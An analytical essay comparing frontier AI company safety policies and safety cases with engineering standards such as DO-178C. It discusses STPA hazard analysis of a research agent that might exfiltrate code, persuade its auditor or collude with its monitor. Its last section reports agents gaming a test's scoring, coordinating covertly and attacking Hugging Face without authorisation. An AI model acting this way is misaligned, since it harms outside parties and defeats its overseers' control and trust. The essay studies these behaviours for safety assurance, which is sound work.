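Some policies similarly depend on what competitors do. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer created equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind allows comparisons with competitors' risks in deployment decisions. One argument for such clauses is that a company that holds back alone may lose its position without making anyone safer. But if each company measures itself against the others, the total risk can grow while every company reports only a small addition.

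The European Union's code for general-purpose AI is a more independent baseline. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and independent experts prepared it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Pistillo wrote, though, that the safety framework required by the second draft had essentially the core elements of existing company policies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the final version's safety and security chapter a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices".

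Measure 4.1 of the code requires a company to define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. To map Google DeepMind's policy onto this clause, an analyst must decide whether its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is measurable. Version 2.0 of the policy described substantially accelerating progress from the rates of 2020 to 2024, with a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Both versions define a capability, but an analyst could reasonably call the earlier one measurable and the later one not. Even the earlier one needs an agreed way to measure the pace of research. METR prints the code's clauses beside extracts from the policies but leaves readers to judge whether the policies meet them.

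### Promises and what companies do

A matching sentence in a policy shows that a company made a commitment, but not that the company carried it out or that the measure works. NVIDIA scores 75% on emergency procedures partly because it commits to regular safety drills, and it would get the same score if it had never held one. xAI said in its policy that it would share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish such results. Stelling and colleagues give the xAI example themselves, and point out that the analysis can also underestimate what a company does, since it may do more than it publishes.

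They also acknowledge that a commitment can score well but be of little use. A company might define its capability thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or choose auditors who know too little. Anthropic scores 75% on external audit for committing to outside reviews about once a year, but it limits those reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could confirm that the company wrote every report it promised without checking whether the safeguards in those reports work.

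Detailed scoring also gives companies a guide to writing a better policy. Some of the published suggestions for raising each company's scores would require real work, while others would require only an extra paragraph. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. People who know the criteria well will naturally write a policy that satisfies many of them, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but it does make it harder to tell how much of the score reflects G42's safety work and how much reflects good drafting.

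Pistillo proposes making safety policies less vague by replacing broad capability thresholds with smaller ones. OpenAI's early policy, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable people could disagree about what that meant. Under Pistillo's proposal, standards bodies would agree on lists of precursory capabilities, the skills a model must have before it can acquire a dangerous capability. Outsiders could then test for each skill and would be more likely to agree on the results. The proposal works only if every listed skill is indispensable. Otherwise, a model might reach the dangerous capability by another route, fail the tests for the listed skills, and appear safe.

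Examining the safeguards directly can reveal things that reading the policy would not. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### How much assurance a given risk demands

Even if their thresholds are open to doubt, ISO 26262 and DO-178C require more work from developers when a failure would be more serious. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that no standard does this for frontier AI, so each developer has to decide for itself how much assurance is enough.

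Several companies have levels that resemble integrity levels, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by safety-assurance researchers, describes them as a potential analogue and favors industry standards for the individual hazards behind the levels. The resemblance is limited because each developer, rather than a standards committee, writes its own levels, judges which one its model has reached and chooses the corresponding safeguards.

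DO-178C adds objectives as the possible harm increases. The policies that Stelling and colleagues scored tend to do the opposite, giving less detail about the safeguards for more capable models, even though those safeguards matter most. Anthropic described its deployment safeguards in detail for its second safety level but gave only general outcomes for the third. OpenAI described its security measures for models with "High" capability but not for those with "Critical" capability. G42 set out deployment safeguards for the first three of its levels but not for the fourth. These omissions are understandable, because developers have had no experience with the most capable models.

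A developer could try to fill the gap by calculating its confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried this with Bloomfield and Rushby's method on part of a case that a model cannot add to the risk of cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but they needed about 99.3% confidence in each one to reach 95% confidence in its conclusion, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

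The result assumes that the components are independent and must all be true. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. They also doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on claims about uncertain future events. They used language models instead of human experts to make the estimates reproducible, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong.

Even if a frontier developer can calculate its confidence reliably, it has no agreed figure to compare the result with. A 5% doubt might be acceptable for a model whose worst misuse is petty fraud, but not for one that could help somebody kill thousands of people.

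### Whether frontier safety cases borrow too little

The first baseline criticism warns against measuring AI by other industries' standards. Feakins and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without most of the practice behind it. Those researchers justify using safety cases by citing the approach's long record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if the researchers adopt the term without the methods used in those industries.

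Their main objection is that many proposed safety cases for frontier AI start too late. These cases argue that a finished model is safe to release, mostly because tests did not find a dangerous capability. In aviation, an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it did not crash during tests. A safety case should therefore start before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model. For the risk that a model helps with weapons, the developer would first consider removing the relevant material from the training data. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record what risk remains and who accepted it.

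Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes that a safety engineer would notice. In one published template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without a warrant to explain why the evidence supports it. Another proposal recommends "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Haddon-Cave suggested that name after the Nimrod accident, but Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and that its supporters meant risk cases to replace safety cases.

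Feakins and colleagues also criticise the choice of hazards. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model trained towards a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions. In ordinary safety engineering it would be a hazard from the start, and the severity of the possible harm would determine how much to do about it. Limiting the analysis to catastrophes is a real weakness, because an analyst who records only catastrophes may miss the minor incidents that give early warning of them.

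Their own example shows how hard it is to do better. They give a simple argument that a frontier model will not lead to a catastrophe, based on controlling two hazards: the model helping with weapons, and the model only pretending to share its developers' aims. A real case would again face the problem that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete. They also recommend the British principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. As they recognise, the possible harm from an existential catastrophe is effectively infinite. If so, no cost is ever disproportionate, and the principle sets no point at which a developer may stop.

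*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier AI needs a different kind of safety case. Traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification, a stable design and known ways of failing. Developers of general-purpose models often discover what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not be told when that model changes. The paper therefore proposes new types of claims and evidence, including arguments that a system is no riskier than the one it replaces.

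The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Feakins and colleagues mostly want to transfer working practices, such as looking for hazards early, keeping a hazard log and revising the case throughout the model's life. They accept that some technical methods, such as formal proof, will probably not work well on large neural networks. Lee and colleagues mostly reject the assumption that evidence collected once will stay valid, which is a reason to keep revising the case. Neither paper tests whether its approach makes a model safer.

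### What an outside auditor can check

The law now provides two kinds of text that an auditor can measure a company against. One is the company's own policy, which California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because the baseline is whatever the company wrote, a company can make its commitment on external tests almost impossible to break by saying that it may commission them, instead of promising to do so before every release.

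This gives companies a reason to write less definite policies. Some had already made theirs less definite. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its policy and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Nothing connects the change with the California law, and a company can change its wording without changing what it does. But an auditor who checks only whether xAI complies with its own policy would find it easier to pass the company under the newer version.

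In the EU, the code gives auditors a text that the company did not write. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Before then, *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, argued that the code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. The code leaves companies to define their own risk levels, so an auditor still has to judge whether a level is measurable and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

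Suppose a company promises to test its models every six months and to add safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. An auditor who finds the test reports on file can confirm that the company followed its policy. Under the code, the auditor would also have to ask whether the threshold was measurable. To find out whether the safeguards work, somebody would have to try to get past them, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring.

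The auditor must also specify which version of the policy applies. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, two more versions in April and another in May, and has since reached version 3.4. METR's and SaferAI's verdicts on version 2.2 are still useful as history, but an auditor can't use them to judge a model released under a later version.

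## General-purpose models without a fixed function or boundary

Mappings of company policies deal with a developer's promises, partly because analysts have little else about a general-purpose model to compare with a standard. ISO 26262 and DO-178C concern products with a defined function, but a language model can plan a holiday, summarise a contract or repair a program, and its developer doesn't know which of these a customer will want.

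### What a clause needs before it can have a verdict

Under an ordinary clause, tests must show that software meets its requirements. Before an analyst can judge compliance, somebody has to define the software's purpose, its operating conditions, the version being assessed, and the boundary between the software and the rest of the system. These are easy to define for the van's speed limiter. Its function fits in one sentence, it has three inputs, each release has a number, and it ends where it sends a torque request.

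Suppose the van's manufacturer gives its programmers a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and changing files, running programs and searching the web. A programmer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent carries out a series of steps until it reports that the job is done. None of the four assumptions holds at the start, but the manufacturer can restore some of them by narrowing how its programmers use the agent.

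| Assumption | The agent in open use | How the manufacturer could narrow the use | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function | Programmers can ask for anything they can describe. | Use the agent only to write code for written requirements, and test that code as usual. | The tests cover the code, but not what the agent did while writing it. |
| Operating conditions | The agent may read any file, web page or request. | Limit its users, files and network access. | Nobody can list all the texts it will read. |
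| Fixed version | The supplier can change the model, and programmers can change its instructions and tools. | Keep one copy of the model, and record its instructions and tools with it. | Each update makes some of the evidence out of date. |
| Boundary | The agent can affect whatever its tools can reach. | Run it in an isolated environment. | Somebody has to show that the isolation works. |

Narrowing works best for the function. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a plan or a piece of code if trusted conventional tools can verify the result. If the agent writes the speed limiter's rule, the manufacturer can review it and run the same four tests as for a human programmer's code. Even structural coverage becomes informative again, because the limiter's behaviour is in the code and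 not in the model's weights. The approach fails when the tools can't analyse an unusual design, or when a request such as "tidy up this project" gives a tester no requirement to work from. The agent might also write a correct speed limiter but delete another team's files in the process.

Operating conditions are harder to restore. The manufacturer decides which files the agent can open, but not what every file contains, and a stranger's comment in a shared library is an input just like the programmer's request. Lee and colleagues observe that instructions, retrieved documents, tools and users' habits shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety without considering them. For the same reason, a model's version number doesn't identify what an assessor tested. If the manufacturer gives the agent access to email, the weights stay the same but the old test results may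 no longer apply.

Isolation is the usual way to restore the boundary, but a technical barrier covers only part of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) attributes some failures of complex systems to drawing the boundary around the equipment or the algorithm and leaving out the people and organisations that help deliver the service. For the coding agent, these include the programmers who approve its changes and the supplier that distributes new versions. Aviation avoids this problem because the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

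Bloomfield and Rushby divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these requirements deal with the hazards. In the last three, they write the specification, verify it and make the overall assurance case. Any learned component is hard to specify and verify. A general-purpose model also makes the first five steps difficult, because its developer doesn't know the application.

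This is a serious loss if their reading of aviation's record is right. They find no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its specification, and trace the failures instead to the fifth step and sometimes to earlier ones. Generality therefore weakens the part of the process where the worst mistakes have happened. They want companies that build applications to carry out the first five steps, and suggest that model developers work through some representative applications in detail, including ordinary ones as well as the most catastrophic.

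### An operational design domain for AI

Khlaaf argues that AI researchers have borrowed techniques from safety and security engineering without the context that makes them work. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, "red teaming" usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model so that its developers can adjust it. She considers this closer to stress testing, since it doesn't measure anyone's readiness for an attack. Methods for scoring security threats are also a poor fit for safety engineering, because they rate how vulnerable a system is to outside harm rather than how it could harm the world around it.

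She makes a similar distinction between safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. In engineering terms, alignment is a requirement about what the system should do. A system can do exactly what its developers intended and still hurt people, as the Airbus and Boeing accidents showed, so meeting that requirement doesn't establish that the system is safe.

Her main objection is that developers of general-purpose models state no operational design domain. Without one, she writes, the number of possible applications makes evaluating the models' risk "intractable". Aviation authorities approve specific designs against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a vehicle of unspecified type. She wrote this in March 2023 with models such as GPT-3 and Bard in mind, and the objection applies more strongly to later, more capable models.

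Khlaaf proposes a domain with five categories:

- the application, such as health or transport
- the people involved, including users, supervisors and those whose data the system uses
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system where the hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- assets, such as money, data and equipment

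The assessor chooses an application and considers every category and how the categories interact. The assessor grades each hazard by severity and likelihood, then grades it again after the developer has reduced the risk. In one of her examples, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training images did not represent such patients properly. In another, a calculation error replaces an automated vehicle's speed limit with an invalid value, and the vehicle accelerates out of control. A good software review might catch the speed limit error. The classifier's failure would be easy to miss in a comparison of software clauses, but her categories lead directly to it because the assessor has to consider training data and race together.

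The size of the search shows why she requires a separate assessment for each intended use. Her sample lists have 17 applications, eight main roles for people, about six main vectors, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset. That makes 8 × 6 × 19 × 7, or roughly 6,000, combinations for a single application and roughly 100,000 for all 17. An assessor could quickly dismiss many of them, but a developer that doesn't restrict its model's use can't leave out any application in advance.

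Choosing an application such as "transport" from a list does little to restrict a coding agent. A van manufacturer's programmers could use the same agent to work on braking software, payroll and a script that sorts drivers' medical records. An automated car can often detect that it has left its design domain, for example when it starts to snow, but the agent would have to infer a script's purpose from a request that may not mention it. A design domain for the agent therefore needs enforcement beyond the label, such as limiting the agent's access to one project.

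Each hazard's grade combines severity and likelihood. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihood to future research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An assessor can therefore rank hazards by severity with some confidence, but has to rely largely on judgement for likelihood.

### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He was responding to the *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, which defines an AI system's safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. He argues that this definition confuses safety with reliability. A single component can be reliable, but safety depends on how the components, people and surroundings behave together.

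His examples show that neither reliability nor safety requires the other. An accurate face recognition system is reliable but dangerous when used by somebody who wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get newer measurements and know how to respond.

Dobbe also applies Leveson's older idea of the "curse of flexibility". The strength of materials limits what engineers can build, but software has no such limit, so developers can always add another function or patch. The limit becomes how much people can understand. Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case, because nobody understands their inner workings well and the companies that build products on them did not train them. For many safety-critical uses, he would prefer a simpler system made for the purpose.

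The word "oxymoron" is too strong for this argument. If safety exists only in a system in use, a speed limiter on a shelf isn't safe either, yet it can be part of a safe van. A general-purpose model could likewise be part of a safe system if the rest of that system controlled its mistakes. Dobbe's own answer to whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe is "In some ways, yes." His argument does establish that a developer can't declare a model safe for every purpose before anyone knows the purposes.

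Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, advise engineers to aim for the "safe use of AI" instead of trying to produce "safe AI". They argue that training a model to behave well can't be enough because it leaves a huge number of individually rare defects. They recommend treating the model as an untrusted component and surrounding it with guards, separate programs that check its outputs or limit its actions.

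How well this works depends on how much of the system is conventional. A car contains a lot of ordinary engineering that can check or override its pedestrian detector. When an AI model has one specific job, engineers can identify the hazards and work out how good the guards have to be. But a general agent may be little more than a language model with some instructions and tools. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is then hard to specify and check, and that a guard may itself need AI. Their advice is therefore hardest to follow for systems with the least fixed function, which is a reason to narrow an agent's job before building guards.

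### Dangers that come with the model

Some dangers depend less on the deployment than on what the model can do. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that harm may come from a system's capabilities rather than from any failure, for instance when a model gives useful help with a biological weapon or an attack on computers. The van manufacturer's coding agent, a bank's chatbot and a school's homework assistant all have the same ability if they are built on that model, unless something in each system blocks it.

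If each deployer assessed only its own system, all of them could reasonably overlook the danger. Suppose one request in a million gets such help from the model, and 5,000 companies each handle 10,000 requests a year. Each company would expect one case in a hundred years, but together they would produce 50 cases a year. The developer is better placed to notice this and act on it, by testing the model once and adding safeguards that every customer receives. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without a deployer's safeguards, so deciding whether to publish also requires assessing the model itself.

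The advocates of safe use accept part of this. In their 2024 report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby write that general-purpose AI "must be assured independently of specific applications or contexts". They add that a model used in many applications faces more demands than any single application, so it should perhaps have stronger assurance, even though this is harder to provide.

The result of a model-level test still depends on the instructions and tools the testers choose and how long they keep trying. A model that completes a dangerous task in the test clearly has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed with better tools, different instructions or some fine-tuning. Model-level tests are therefore better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. This fits with Dobbe's argument, since a model can't be safe apart from its use, but it can have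 an ability that would make many uses unsafe.

A developer can also be assessed against some ordinary clauses without knowing how its model will be used, such as those on recording which version it released, protecting the weights from theft and documenting its tests. A clause on whether the model's errors could injure anyone cannot be assessed until a deployer has a particular use in mind.

### STPA for an AI company's research agent

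*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions instead of failed parts, to one narrow use of a language model. In the example, staff at an imaginary AI company use an agent for research. The agent can read and write the company's code, run experiments and browse the web. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, and the main worry is that it might send secret code outside the company.

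The analysis covers the whole company, including the staff who give the agent work, the automated monitors that check it, a human auditor and a team that can shut it down. One of the monitors is another copy of the agent's own model. Mylius listed six losses and started from an existing set of 18 hazards. He concentrated on the loss of intellectual property and on the hazard that the agent transmits sensitive data. He found several ways in which each control action could be unsafe, then chose four of these unsafe actions and worked out a scenario for each:

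- The team detects an attempt to send data out but delays the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished.
- A command to clear the agent's memory doesn't work because of a bug, and nothing checks the result.
- The agent persuades the auditor to approve work that the auditor should have rejected.
- The agent keeps information from one task to the next in files that it has permission to change.

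Testing required by a software clause could have exposed the bug. The delayed shutdown has organisational causes, including security staff who lack the authority to overrule research managers. The auditor's case has both a technical and a human cause, since the agent needs a way to address the auditor and the auditor has to be open to persuasion. An analyst who examined only the model would find at most the technical cause.

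The imaginary company came from *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* by Korbak and colleagues, so the result can be compared with an existing safety argument. Mylius says that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that his analysis identified factors the argument would have to address to give more assurance. He also shows how to turn the analysis into a safety case. The claim that the company prevents a loss rests on claims about hazards, which rest on claims about unsafe actions and their causes, and these rest on evidence that particular safeguards are in place. If the company changes how it clears the agent's memory, a reviewer can follow these links to find which claims to re-examine.

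The study is a demonstration, and its four scenarios can't show how many more scenarios a full analysis would find or which are the most dangerous. The 18 hazards came from earlier threat modelling, so the study tests STPA's ability to find causes more than its ability to find new hazards. It doesn't examine a real company and leaves out everything before deployment. Nobody analysed the same system with another method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

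Mylius cites one encouraging example of the effort STPA takes. Two Google engineers spent five months working part-time on an STPA of a service's reliability, and the company concluded that finding the defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is the company's own judgement about a different kind of system, so Mylius recommends that an AI company try a small pilot and compare the results with its current methods.

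### A hazard among many agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

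According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, which summarises METR's and OpenAI's reports, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents began by looking for ways to cheat the test's scoring system, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), they could not have achieved their goals individually. OpenAI's report, which The Indian Express quotes in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

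Assessing one model clause by clause would have identified part of this hazard. A requirement to measure the model's ability to attack computers clearly applies, since OpenAI was running the test for that purpose. A requirement to isolate the agent from the outside world applies too. But an assessor who checked the isolation with a single agent could not have learned whether agents could contact one another. With 1,200 agents, there are 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs that might communicate.

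An old clause might have helped reveal the hazard if the analyst had drawn the boundary differently. DO-178C has an objective on how data and control pass between parts of the software. If the analyst treats the model as the component, the agents are all copies of the same thing, and the objective gives no reason to ask about messages between them. Treating the whole test environment as the system brings in 1,200 agents and the internal services they share, so the analyst would be led directly to ask what passes between them. This is easier to see in hindsight, but it means that the choice of boundary also contributed to the missed hazard.

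STPA also depends on the boundary in this way. The scenario in which an agent stores information for its own later use comes close to what happened, and an analyst could have then asked which other agents might read that information. Mylius also mentions that the agent might collude with the copy of itself that monitors it. But his diagram has only one research agent, so an analyst using it has little reason to ask what hundreds of them might do together.

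The incident also complicates the case for assessing models separately from their uses. Shivam reports that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. The test was therefore a use of the models, with its own operating conditions and boundary, and it needed a hazard analysis like any other use. Agents had already been leaving notes for one another during training runs since May, and when OpenAI rebuilt the service they had used, they found another way within days to exchange messages. The repair did not remove the hazard, which came from running many agents with access to a shared service.

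Both reports support the claim that the agents communicated, but the evidence about their reasons is weaker. OpenAI restricted the outside investigators to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

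Other agents had already misbehaved in ways that a narrow boundary could hide. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious cases. Their questions would include which safeguards were active, what in the training might have led to the behaviour, and whether different copies of a model had worked together.
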